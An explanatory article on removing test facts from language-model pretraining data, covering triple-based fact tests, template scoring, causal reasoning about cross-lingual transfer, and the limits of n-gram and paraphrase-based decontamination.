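# Removing test facts from pretraining data by matching subject, relation and object

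## Facts as triples, and how a language model is tested on them

Researchers can study how a language model learned a fact by removing test facts from its pretraining data. They choose the facts to test, delete every training passage that states them, train a model on the remaining text and see which questions it can still answer. Each fact must be in a form that a program can search for in billions of words and that researchers can turn into a test question. The usual form is the triple, which splits a fact into a subject, a relation and an object.

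Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Training then adjusts the model to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The model learns facts, such as those about Albert Einstein, as a by-product of predicting text. Even small research models need a lot of text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studied whether facts learned in English become available in Persian, using models of 572 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The English stage used 187 billion tokens and the Persian stage up to 60 billion more, far too much text for anyone to search by hand for sentences about where Einstein died.

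### Triples, identifiers and surface forms

That fact, written as a triple, is (Albert Einstein, place of death, Princeton). The relation comes from a fixed list, which in most studies is Wikidata's. Wikidata is a free knowledge base, hosted by the Wikimedia Foundation, that gives every entity an identifier beginning with Q and every relation an identifier beginning with P. Place of death is P20. The identifier is the same in every language and for every phrasing, so P20 covers "died in", "passed away in" and the equivalent phrases in Persian.

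Running text names entities with strings rather than such numbers, and any string that names an entity is one of its surface forms. Einstein appears as "Albert Einstein", "Einstein", "A. Einstein" and under various misspellings; Princeton appears as "Princeton", "Princeton, New Jersey" and "Princeton, NJ". Other languages add more surface forms. Persian allows several spellings and synonyms for the same thing, and Oji and colleagues list them all for each entity. One surface form can also name several entities, since "Princeton" is a university as well as a town, and many people other than the physicist are called Einstein. One surface form is enough to ask a question about a fact, but deleting the fact requires all of them, because sentences that use a name missing from the list stay in the corpus.

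Triples suit some facts better than others. A person dies in only one place, but a country can have several neighbours. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, point to an older test that accepts only "Poland" as the country Germany borders and marks "Denmark" wrong. They also excluded relations such as residence, whose answers change over time. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use whole propositions instead of triples, because facts in ordinary prose often involve several relations or complicated ones. Experiments on triples therefore cover only a limited and fairly simple part of what a model might know.

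### From a triple to a score

A template turns the triple into a declarative sentence with two slots, for example "{subject} passed away in {object}". If only the subject is filled in and the model continues freely, it can give a true answer of the wrong kind, such as "Albert Einstein passed away in 1955", which gives a year instead of a place. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem with television programmes, where a model asked where a show first aired may well answer "tv".

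Researchers therefore usually fix a candidate set, which contains the correct object and some wrong ones of the same type. Oji and colleagues use four wrong objects per triple and check that each is false for that subject. The results depend heavily on how close the wrong objects are to the correct one. A candidate set also helps when several places are correct answers. Einstein died in Princeton, in New Jersey and in the United States, but the set includes only one of these.

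The model never sees the list. For each candidate the researchers write out the complete sentence and compute how probable the model finds it. With $T$ templates, the score of a candidate object $o$ is

$$S(o)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n_{t,o}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{t,o}}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_{n_{t,o}}$ are the tokens of template $t$ with the subject and $o$ filled in. The inner sum is the log-probability of the whole sentence. Dividing by the number of tokens $n_{t,o}$ normalises for length, and the outer average runs over the templates. The candidate with the highest $S(o)$ counts as the model's answer. Since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, "highest" means closest to zero. Accuracy is the share of triples on which the correct object comes out on top.

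This example applies the rule to invented numbers. Template 1 is "Albert Einstein passed away in {object}" and template 2 is "Albert Einstein died in the city of {object}". Suppose each word is one token, so "New York" is two tokens and each of the other names is one.

| Candidate | Template 1: total ÷ tokens | Template 2: total ÷ tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | −15.0 ÷ 6 = −2.50 | −16.0 ÷ 8 = −2.00 | −2.25 |
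| Berlin | −14.4 ÷ 6 = −2.40 | −18.0 ÷ 8 = −2.25 | −2.325 |
| New York | −18.2 ÷ 7 = −2.60 | −19.8 ÷ 9 = −2.20 | −2.40 |

Princeton wins, and the model gets the point. On template 1 alone Berlin would have won.

That flip is why Oji and colleagues average over five templates. Models can be sensitive to wording. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, a 2018 model from Google that fills in a hidden word in a sentence. Its large version chose the right object for 48.1% of facts with one standard phrasing per relation, but for only 29.5% under every phrasing. Current large models seem to have mostly overcome this problem. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 of them and found no significant effect of phrasing. But retraining experiments use small models, for which phrasing is more of a concern. In the Persian study, accuracy differed by at most 5.2 points between templates. This is somewhat reassuring,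 but a model can have the same accuracy on two templates and still answer different questions correctly.

Dividing by length is more contentious. Without the division, a long name is penalised for its length, since each extra token multiplies in another probability below one, but dividing can overcorrect. In template 2 of the table, New York's total is clearly worse than Berlin's, yet its average is better, because "York" is nearly certain after "New" and pulls the average up. Wiland and colleagues compared the two rules and found that averaging tends to give worse results than summing, for about this reason. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), who retrained models on altered data in *Rewriting History*, tried several normalisations on their factual questions and got the best performance with none. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) also use the plain sum in *Under the Influence*.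 The choice of rule doesn't undermine comparisons within a study, where the filtered and unfiltered models are scored the same way, but it is a good reason not to compare raw accuracies between studies.

### LAMA, ParaRel and BEAR

Three collections of such questions recur in this work. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, which holds about 34,000 facts from 41 Wikidata relations plus some smaller sources. The model must pick one missing token from a shared vocabulary of roughly 21,000. ParaRel, by Elazar and colleagues, supplies 328 phrasings for 38 of those relations and restricts the answer to objects that occur with the relation. BEAR, by Wiland and colleagues, is smaller, with 7,731 questions on 60 relations and three templates per relation, but it ranks complete sentences, so answers can be any length.

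LAMA's format can't test objects that span several tokens, and RoBERTa, a widely used model, splits 88% of the names of UN member countries this way. ParaRel also excludes multi-token objects, which leaves it with 26,813 subject–object pairs. Both ParaRel and BEAR are still in use. Nadkarni and colleagues built their retraining experiments on ParaRel, and Sindlinger and colleagues took their factual questions from BEAR. Oji and colleagues wrote their own set of 500 triples because the older collections were made only for testing, and many of their facts hardly occur in Persian text, so deleting them would change nothing.

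### Chance, and choosing against answering

A model that guesses at random among five candidates is right 20% of the time. This chance level, one divided by the number of candidates, is needed to interpret any accuracy figure. Wiland and colleagues put it at 4.7% on BEAR, where most questions have far more than five candidates.

A model can beat random guessing without knowing the facts, though, by always giving a relation's most common answer. In LAMA's relation for the continent on which a place lies, the answer is Antarctica in 72% of cases, because Wikidata lists many small islands there, so a model that always answers Antarctica scores 72%. Over the whole Wikidata part of LAMA, Petroni and colleagues report that always naming a relation's most frequent object scores 22.0%, against 32.3% for the large BERT. BEAR balances its answers so that each one is correct equally often, which removes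 the advantage of this strategy, but a model may still favour some objects whatever the subject.

In the Persian study, a model trained only on English still chose the right Persian sentence 26.0% of the time when the wrong candidates were close to the right one, and 31.4% of the time when they were random. With 500 questions, random guessing would score within four points of 20% about 95 times in 100, so luck is a poor explanation for these results. Oji and colleagues sensibly use these scores, rather than 20%, as their floor. Nadkarni and colleagues guard against luck differently, by counting a fact as learned only if the model, after first answering the question correctly, keeps doing so at every saved stage of training up to a fixed later point.

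Even well above the floor, a correct choice is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct free answer. A model choosing among five candidates only has to rank "Princeton" above four other places, whereas a model answering freely has to rank it above everything else it might have written. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that choosing requires only that a model can separate the right option from the wrong ones. They trained a model to pick the correct option without ever showing it the question. It reached 39% on MMLU, a standard exam-style test where chance is 25%, and 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots answered questions on the day's news with and without five options, and removing the options lowered their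 scores by about 11 to 22 points, depending on the model.

These experiments show the model the answer options, so it can reason by elimination or spot the odd one out. Template scoring prevents both by not showing the options, but the model can still favour "Princeton" because the name often appears near "Einstein", even if it has no information about where he died. I would not assume that this shortcut has a smaller effect than the other two.

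Free answers, by contrast, can underestimate a model's knowledge, partly because an acceptable answer may not match the wording of the answer key. In an example from *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025), a model names "marble" as the material of the Washington Square Arch and gets no credit because the answer key has "Tuckahoe marble". Using a second language model to mark the answers can correct much of this problem. Chandak and colleagues found that recent models agree with human markers about as well as humans agree with each other.

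The rest of the loss is real, because models can fail to produce facts they store. Calderon and colleagues asked questions in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at that club. Among facts that GPT-5 demonstrably stores, it correctly answered 82.9% of the questions without options in the direction of the source text and 74% in reverse. When the questions were multiple choice, the reversed ones were no harder for any of the 13 models. In a more extreme case from *Inside-Out* (2025), a model ranks the correct answer above every wrong candidate but fails to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

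This makes candidate ranking a sensitive but indiscriminate test in experiments that delete facts. If a filtered model scores at chance even when it only has to rank five sentences, that is good evidence that little of the fact got through the filter. A high score may reflect the fact itself, a loose association between two names, or a bias towards certain answers.

Petroni and colleagues similarly warned that BERT's high scores in their first results did not mean it had reached its answers "for the right reasons", since it might have learned only which names tend to occur together. If a model ranks "Princeton" first as Einstein's place of death, it may have trained on a biography that states where he died, or on a hundred pages that mention his years in Princeton but never his death. In the Persian study, the model may have transferred the fact from English. The score is the same in every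 case, so it shows that the model answers correctly but not where the answer came from.

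## When a fact in the training data counts as leakage

A test fact in the training text counts as leakage when a study's claim requires that the model was not exposed to it there. This isn't a concern for studies that only need to show that a model answers correctly. But if a study makes a claim about where the answer came from, a few sentences in the wrong part of the training text can invalidate the result.

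On this definition, whether a sentence is a leak depends on the claim researchers want to test. The Persian for "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" is a leak if they want to know whether facts learned in English carry over into Persian, because the model can learn the fact directly from the Persian text. The same sentence is ordinary training data if they want to know how many facts a Persian model has picked up. Leakage also differs from benchmark contamination, where the training text contains the test questions themselves, because an encyclopedia article can leak a fact years before anyone writes the test.

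### The argument for deleting facts

The case for filtering a corpus is short:

1. The study claims that the model got its correct answers from source A.
2. The model could also have got them from source B.
3. So a correct answer supports the claim only if the researchers close source B.

In the Persian study by Oji and colleagues, A is the English text and B is the Persian text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Persian text alone would let the model answer 90% of the questions. A correct answer then has a probability of 0.9 without transfer from English and at most 1 with it, so it favours transfer by a factor of at most about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. If the researchers delete the Persian statements, a model without transfer can only guess among five candidates, and the factor can reach 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5.

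Many studies never make the claim in step 1, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Petroni and colleagues, for example, asked how much BERT could recall, and for that question it didn't matter which text BERT had learned a fact from.

For step 2, the corpus must contain the sentence and the model must be able to learn from it. The running example, place of death, is a poor one here, because all of the models that Oji and colleagues tested stayed near or below their floor in both languages, and deleting every Persian sentence about the subjects made no difference. The small models hadn't learned these facts even from the full Persian corpus, so the leak did not affect their scores. But the researchers could only find this out by training models with and without the sentences, so the result gives little reason to skip the filter.

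The conclusion is a little too strong. Instead of closing B, researchers could measure what it contributes and subtract that. They could train one model on Persian only and another on both languages, and credit English with the difference. But this undercounts what English can supply when the two languages contain some of the same facts. Suppose that out of 100 facts, Persian text can supply 90 and English text 40, and that 36 of the 40 are among the 90. The Persian-only model answers 90 questions and the bilingual model 94, so subtraction credits English with 4 facts when it could have supplied 40. Subtraction answers the legitimate but different question of how much English adds to Persian.

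Closing B isn't always enough, because a loose association between two names can also produce a correct answer. The argument works by ruling out alternatives, so it is weaker if it misses any.

### The causal graph of the Persian study

Oji and colleagues set out their alternatives as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For each fact it has four variables, all of them either 0 or 1:

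- $X_e$ is 1 if English pretraining gave the model access to the fact.
- $X_p$ is 1 if the Persian training text made the fact available.
- $M$ is 1 if shallow cues can lead the model to the answer, such as the tendency of Persian names to go with Iranian cities.
- $Y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly in Persian.

English exposure, Persian exposure and shallow cues can each produce a correct answer. Transfer is the effect of $X_e$ on $Y$.

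They write this effect with the do-operator from Judea Pearl's theory of causality. $\text{do}(X_p=0)$ means setting $X_p$ to 0 and leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from selecting facts for which $X_p$ is already 0, because facts that never come up in Persian text are mostly obscure. English text tends to neglect them too, so a model would do badly on them even if transfer worked well. Deleting a well-known fact from the Persian text avoids this problem.

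The simplest measure of what English contributes would be

$$E[Y\mid \text{do}(X_e=1)]-E[Y\mid \text{do}(X_e=0)]$$

where $E[Y\mid\dots]$ is the expected value of $Y$ under the stated conditions. Since $Y$ is 0 or 1, that is just the share of questions the model gets right. But this measure suffers from the overlap described above: where Persian text already supplies the answer, adding English changes little. Oji and colleagues therefore hold the other two causes at 0 and vary only English exposure. Let $q(x)$ be the share of questions the model gets right when $X_e$ is set to $x$ in this way:

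$$q(x)=E[Y\mid \text{do}(X_e=x,\;X_p=0,\;M=0)]$$

The controlled effect is then

$$\text{ACE}^{*}=q(1)-q(0)$$

$\text{ACE}^{*}$ is the controlled version of the average causal effect (ACE). It compares a model trained on the facts in English with one trained without them. Neither model was trained on the facts in Persian, and neither can use shallow cues. $\text{ACE}^{*}$ therefore doesn't describe an ordinary bilingual model, which can draw on both languages.

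No experiment can set all of these values exactly. Oji and colleagues approximate $\text{do}(X_p=0)$ by deleting Persian sentences. They cannot switch off $M$ directly, so they use wrong candidates that are close to the right one. For an Iranian's birthplace, the wrong answers are other major Iranian cities, so the name alone no longer reveals the answer. They assume that the remaining cues are negligible, which seems optimistic because close candidates neutralise a cue that points to a region, but not one that links a person to a particular city.

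The bigger difficulty is implementing $\text{do}(X_e=0)$, because the experiments start from a finished English model that was already trained on whatever its corpus contains about the test facts. To get the comparison model, Oji and colleagues would have to filter the English corpus and repeat the English stage. They instead assume that such a model would score at chance, which is 20% with five candidates.

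A floor of 20% looks too low, because the English-only model scored 26.0% in Persian. The model trained on the most strictly filtered Persian text scored 32.4%, so raising the floor from 20% to 26.0% cuts the controlled effect by about half, from 12.4 percentage points to 6.4.

Even 26.0% isn't quite $q(0)$, because the English-only model has read the facts in English, so its $X_e$ is 1, and it lacks all Persian text instead of just the test facts. A model trained only on the filtered Persian corpus would be a closer stand-in, but Oji and colleagues trained their Persian-only model on the full corpus. A filtered one might well score above 26.0%, since Persian text without the test facts still shows which answers are common for each relation. The true effect would then be smaller than 6.4 points.

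Most of these errors make transfer look larger than it is, including leftover cues, leftover Persian statements and a floor that is too low. Oji and colleagues conclude that transfer is very limited, so these errors don't undermine their main finding, but they would cast doubt on a study that reported a lot of transfer under the same assumptions.

The formula also treats $X_e$ as 1 for every test fact. This simplification has the opposite effect, because a model may not learn every fact in the English text it is trained on. The English model answers only 55.2% of the questions correctly in English, and it can't transfer facts it hasn't learned. Averaging over all 500 triples therefore understates transfer, so the study also reports Persian accuracy separately for the facts that a model gets right in English.

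### Other claims that depend on the source

Some methods trace a model's answer back to the training examples most responsible for it. Researchers can check such a method by deleting the examples it picks out, retraining the model and seeing whether the answer changes. Source A is then the handful of deleted passages, and source B is every other passage that states the same fact. Suppose the method picks a biography that helped teach the model where Einstein died, but 200 other pages also give the place. The retrained model still answers "Princeton", so the method seems to have failed even though it chose correctly. If researchers first delete every statement of the fact, they can put chosen passages back and know that nothing else in the corpus supplies it.

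Testing whether a model inferred a fact requires a more selective filter, which deletes the conclusion but keeps the premises. Suppose researchers want to show that a model inferred that Einstein died in New Jersey from the facts that he died in Princeton and that Princeton is in New Jersey. In the Persian study, the Persian and English text are in separate corpora, so Oji and colleagues could delete every Persian sentence that names Einstein and leave the English text untouched. Here the same filter would delete the premise that he died in Princeton. A narrower filter, which deletes only sentences that name both Einstein and New Jersey, would still remove "Einstein died in Princeton, New Jersey", which states both a premise and the conclusion.

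Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, measured a leak of this kind. FactNet links Wikidata statements to the Wikipedia passages that express them, and one of its tests is knowledge graph completion. A system gets a subject and a relation, or a relation and an object, and must rank every entity as a candidate for the missing place. The score is the mean reciprocal rank,

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

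where $N$ is the number of questions and $r_i$ is the rank of the correct entity on question $i$. A correct entity in first place earns 1, in second place 0.5 and in fourth place 0.25.

One of the systems, KG-S2S, also reads short descriptions of the entities, compiled from Wikipedia. These may contain a value for the relation being tested, so Shen and colleagues mask such values. Without masking, the system could copy the answer from the text, and its mean reciprocal rank rose by 0.053, from 0.298 to 0.351. With masking, KG-S2S beat CompGCN, a system that uses only the graph, by 0.014. Most of the apparent benefit of reading unmasked descriptions would therefore have come from the leak.

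This leak was in text that the system reads at test time, so it is weak evidence of how large a leak from a pretraining corpus would be. The system can read a description while it answers, but a model can use a fact from pretraining only if it learned and retained that fact.

### Models that keep their facts in an external store

Some newer language models are designed to look facts up instead of memorising them. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained models to do this with a database of triples. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, replaced the database with a store of free-form text snippets, which the model searches with a vector taken from its internal state. Both groups claim that the facts come from the store (source A) and not from the model's parameters (source B).

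Neither paper describes deleting test facts during data preparation. Both groups use masking. An annotation program marks factual values in the training text, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and training excludes the marked tokens from the loss, the quantity it minimises. The model still receives the date as input, but predicting it at the marked position doesn't lower the loss. Zhao and colleagues insert the looked-up date just before the date in the original sentence, so the model can lower the loss on the original date by copying the inserted one.

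Masking stops working wherever the annotation fails. Feldman and colleagues checked their annotations on the openings of 25 Wikipedia articles, using another language model as the main judge. The annotators had missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. Even at this low rate, training would leave some six million facts unmasked, because the store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries. Some of the questions the annotators wrote to train the search also revealed facts, which the model could then memorise.

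Both groups also tested their models with the store switched off. The table compares the results with those of an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text. T-REx, from the Wikidata part of LAMA, is a set of sentences to complete. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions. FActScore is the share of statements in a generated biography that are found to be correct.

| Model and test | Ordinary model | Store on | Store off |
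|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 382M parameters: T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, 382M parameters: FActScore | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360M parameters: T-REx | 46.3% | 47.4% | 27.4% |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360M parameters: TriviaQA | 7.5% | 31.4% | 6.0% |
| Feldman and colleagues, 360M parameters: FActScore | 10.0% | 34.2% | 18.7% |

The drops show that the models rely heavily on their stores. It is harder to tell how much knowledge remains in the parameters. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some does, and the score of 38.5% on T-REx seems to support this. But always naming a relation's most frequent object already scores 22.0% on the Wikidata part of LAMA, though Petroni and colleagues count somewhat differently, so a good part of the 38.5% may involve no knowledge of the subject. Oddly, the last row shows that the model of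 Feldman and colleagues writes more accurate biographies with its store off than the ordinary model does, perhaps because it has retained some facts or because it sticks to safer statements.

To help settle this, researchers could train an ordinary model of the same size on text without the test facts and measure how well it does on T-REx from habit and hints alone. If a masked model with its store off did clearly better, the masked model's parameters would probably hold some of the facts.

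### Studies that need the facts to be present

Language models are supposed to learn facts from text, so it may be unclear why a test fact in the training data should count as leakage. A model that is trained on text stating where Einstein died, and later answers that question correctly, has worked as intended.

Whether a fact in the training data counts as leakage depends on what researchers conclude from the model's answer. If they conclude that the model knows where Einstein died, the objection is right, and a Persian sentence that taught it the fact is not contamination. If they conclude that the model carried the fact over from English, the same sentence means that the answer is not evidence of transfer, even though the model learned from it properly. The objection does rule out the common shortcut of treating a filtered score as a model's "real" knowledge and an unfiltered score as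 inflated, since both scores are real and measure different things.

Test facts should stay in the training data when the test measures recall. *MAPLE* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares six techniques for getting a model to produce facts it has already learned, including special prompts and changes to its internal activations. If a fact was missing from the training data, a technique that fails to produce it is not at fault, so the paper checks that its test facts are present.

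They started with a March 2022 copy of Wikipedia, which predates the training data cut-off of every model they compared. The early date makes it likely, but not certain, that a fact was in the training text, so they also searched the public pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, one of the models they tested. For each triple, they took the sentences in its source Wikipedia article that mention both the subject and the object, under any of their Wikidata aliases. They ran each sentence through REBEL, a program that extracts triples from text, and kept it only if REBEL returned the same triple. Then they searched the OLMo 2 corpus for exact copies of the remaining sentences. They kept a triple in the test if at least one of its sentences appeared there, which left 1,303 of the 3,254 triples.

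A model can learn a fact that is present in its training data, but as Joo and colleagues point out, presence doesn't guarantee that it will. They searched OLMo 2's corpus, not the corpora of the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in the comparison, so the check is only a proxy for those models. A transfer study needs to check both that the fact is present in the source-language data and that it is absent from the target-language data.

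Showing that a fact is absent from a corpus is much harder than showing that it is present. Joo and colleagues need only one verbatim sentence to show that a fact is present. If their search misses a paraphrase, they may lose a usable question, which matters little because 1,303 remain. But when a study requires the fact to be absent, every paraphrase that the search misses is a leak.

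## Other ways to keep test facts out of training, and what each misses

Language model developers already use fast, well-documented tools to search their training data for the tests they plan to use. These tools match the wording of a test question, but a study like the Persian one has to remove a fact however it is worded. Some researchers avoid searching by choosing different test questions, inventing the facts or stripping names from the corpus. Each of these methods supports only some claims.

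### How n-gram matching works

The standard defence against benchmark contamination is n-gram matching. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, so "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" contains three 3-grams: "Albert Einstein died", "Einstein died in" and "died in Princeton". A text of $m$ words contains $m-n+1$ n-grams, or none if it is shorter than $n$ words. The filter lists the test's n-grams and flags any training text that contains one of them. Filters commonly use 13-grams, a choice that goes back to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Two texts rarely share 13 words in a row by chance, so a match usually means that one was copied from the other or both were copied from a third.

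NeMo Curator, a toolkit for preparing training data, is a typical implementation. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination* describes three steps, here with the default settings:

1. The program splits the test texts into words and stores their n-grams, in various sizes up to 13 words.
2. It searches every document in the corpus for these n-grams and counts how often each one occurs in the corpus as a whole.
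3. It cuts out each match along with up to 200 characters on either side, which splits the document. It keeps only fragments longer than 200 characters, and it discards a document entirely if it would need more than ten splits.

Step 3 skips any n-gram that occurs more than ten times, on the assumption that it is an ordinary phrase. Even a 13-word n-gram can be an ordinary phrase. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small Microsoft model, gives examples that its filter is meant to ignore, such as the lettered true-or-false options in exam questions.

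Exempting frequent phrases makes sense for test questions, but it is wrong for facts because it keeps the ones repeated most often. If the corpus contains the test sentence "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" 500 times, the filter treats it as a stock phrase and keeps every copy, but it removes an obscure fact that is stated only once. Researchers can raise the frequency limit, but the filter would then start to delete real stock phrases.

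The Allen Institute for AI built a tool called decon for its open model Olmo 3 (*Olmo 3*, 2025). In the detection phase, decon saves time by sampling n-grams at regular intervals through a document and comparing only those with the n-grams of the tests. When it finds a match, it starts the cluster expansion phase, in which it moves outwards from the match in both directions and counts how many neighbouring n-grams also match. The count helps distinguish copied questions, which produce dense clusters of matches, from chance matches. If it exceeds a threshold, decon removes the whole document.

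This tool needed several revisions. The first version failed on SQuAD, a reading test, because of a preprocessing error, and on DROP, which asks short questions about long passages. The Olmo team now matches the question, answer and passage separately. The question match counts most, and the other two support it when a question is short or edited. The tool is therefore not mainly aimed at documents that state the answer without containing the question.

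The Olmo team also used decon only on the last stages of training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, these stages came to 150 billion tokens, after 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining. This is reasonable for a developer who wants credible benchmark scores, but in a study that requires a fact to be absent, it would leave about 97.5% of the training text unchecked.

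### The same fact in different words

Consider the test question "In which American town did the physicist Albert Einstein die in April 1955?" It has 13 words and therefore exactly one 13-gram, the whole question. A biography might contain this paragraph:

> On 17 April 1955 a blood vessel burst in Einstein's abdomen, and he refused surgery. He died early the next morning at Princeton Hospital, not far from his home on Mercer Street.

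The paragraph contains the answer to the question, but the longest run of words they share is "April 1955", so neither a 13-gram filter nor a 3-gram filter can flag it. A 2-gram filter would, but it would also flag every other page that contains that phrase.

Shorter n-grams help catch lightly edited copies. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared lengths of 8, 10, 13 and 20 words. On almost all the benchmarks tested, lengths above 8 missed contaminated questions that the models had done better on because of the contamination. But many test sentences about facts are shorter than 8 words. "Albert Einstein passed away in Princeton" has six, so a filter with a fixed length of 8 or 13 words can't match it. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out this problem and the more basic one that two sentences can mean the same thing without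 sharing any n-gram.

### What the filters remove and change

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, retrained models to measure the effect of a 13-gram filter. They were studying a method that selects the 20% of training documents whose word frequencies best match a set of tests. On seven tests, a 1.34-billion-parameter model trained on the selected documents scored 4.13 percentage points higher than one trained on randomly chosen documents. Leaked test questions could have explained this lead, since documents containing them would match the tests well.

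To check, they took all 630 million documents of DCLM, a public corpus of web text, and removed every one that shared a 13-gram with any of 303,139 test items. This deleted about 820,000 documents, or 0.13% of the corpus. They then repeated the selection and trained new models, and the lead fell to 3.40 points.

The experiment detected no effect from removing leaked questions. After the removal, the gap between the model trained on selected documents and the one trained on random documents shrank by 0.73 points. The first model lost only 0.22 points, from 62.39% to 62.17%, while the second improved by 0.51 points. Deleting leaked questions is unlikely to improve a model, and scores for random selection vary by about half a point when only the training seed changes.

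Kim and colleagues conclude that contamination can't explain the lead. Their result supports this for copied questions but not for reworded ones, which their filter would have missed.

The results in *Olmo 3* are more mixed. The team trained one model on decontaminated data and another on the original data. The model trained on the original data scored substantially higher on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva, a mathematics test. Some of this difference may be legitimate, because the filter also removed examples that the benchmarks provide for training, including more than 60,000 from DROP. The original data also contained all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, yet the model trained on it scored slightly worse on GSM8K than the model trained on decontaminated data. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing and thought it happened because the leaked copies were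 formatted differently from the test. A leak can be present without affecting the score, as with place of death in the Persian study.

### Reworded test items

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed early on that rewording easily defeats these filters. It also tested embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. An embedding search finds reworded questions but also flags many texts that only share their topic. The paper's proposed solution was to use embeddings to make a shortlist and then ask a language model whether each candidate is a reworded test item.

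In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used this two-stage search on all of Olmo 3's later training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that teach a model enough to solve a test item, however different the wording. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which come from programming contests.

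The existing filters would have removed very few of these duplicates:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training items are semantic duplicates of test items. They then fine-tuned models on data with that share of reworded items from MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR items that had no duplicates in the data.

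These figures can't be applied to facts. Learning to solve one puzzle may help a model solve the next, but learning where Einstein died doesn't reveal where Marie Curie died. The search also counted a training item as a duplicate if it posed a more general problem, which has no clear equivalent for a place of death. The reason the filters failed does apply to facts, since they compare strings and the same fact can be written as many different strings.

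Some developers now use language models as judges in their own pipelines. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a procedure in which two similarity measures produce a shortlist, and a language model then compares each training sample on it with the test question it resembles. The model labels each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leak of the answer, a leak of the method or harmless. It judged about 3% of the pairs to be severely contaminated, and the pipeline removes the training samples in those pairs.

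The judge should catch many reworded questions, but the pipeline first reduces each sample to its problem statement, which works for exercises and not for biographies. Researchers could instead show the judge a paragraph and a test fact, and ask whether the paragraph states the fact. They would still need a shortlist, because 500 facts and a billion paragraphs make 500 billion pairs. They could make one with little compute by searching for the names of the subject and the object.

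### Dropping exposed items from the test

Researchers can also leave the corpus alone and remove the exposed questions from the test. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), on a tool for searching very large corpora, uses a simple measure of exposure. It takes the 50-character strings in a test item, starting a new string at each word, and computes

$$\eta=\frac{\text{number of these strings that occur in the corpus}}{\text{number of these strings}}$$

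An item is clean if $\eta$ is below 20%, suspicious if $\eta$ is at least 20% but below 80%, and dirty if $\eta$ is 80% or more. The Einstein question above is 75 characters long and yields five such strings. If only one of them occurs in the corpus, $\eta$ is 20% and the question is suspicious.

Dropping exposed test items requires searching the training corpus but not retraining the model, so researchers can do it for any finished model with an open corpus. It supports the claim that a score doesn't depend on questions the model had seen word for word. Kim and colleagues used shared 13-grams to identify exposed items and dropped 161 of 36,934. Their selection method's lead rose from 4.13 to 4.16 points, but removing so few items could hardly have changed the result much.

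For facts, the labels are misleading, because the Einstein question counts as clean even if the corpus contains a thousand biographies that give his place of death but never this question. Researchers could instead drop every question whose answer the corpus states in any form. But they would then have to find all the paraphrases, which is the problem they wanted to avoid, and the test would lose nearly all well-known facts. This would leave the Persian study with mostly obscure facts, which the model may never have learned in English.

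### Facts newer than the corpus

One alternative is to ask only about events that happened after the corpus was complete. Text collected in 2024 can't report a death in 2026, so researchers don't have to search it for the answer, however worded.

Asking about events that happened after the pretraining data was collected is a good way to show that an answer came from somewhere else. For example, when a chatbot correctly answers a question about the day's news, it probably found the answer by searching the web. The method could also support a claim about transfer between languages. Researchers could train a model on a Persian corpus from 2023 and an English one from 2026, then ask it in Persian about events in between.

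The choice of facts is narrow, though, and excludes almost everything in an encyclopedia, such as Einstein's place of death. Recent facts have also had less time to accumulate mentions, so a small model may not learn them from the English text.

A cut-off date keeps reports of an event out of the training data, but not clues to it. If a physicist has lived in Princeton for thirty years, a model can guess where she will die. Researchers would normally measure such guessing with a comparison model, but a good one is hard to find here. A model trained on a newer Persian corpus would have the test facts in its training data, along with everything else written in Persian since 2023. Any difference between the two models could come from that additional text.

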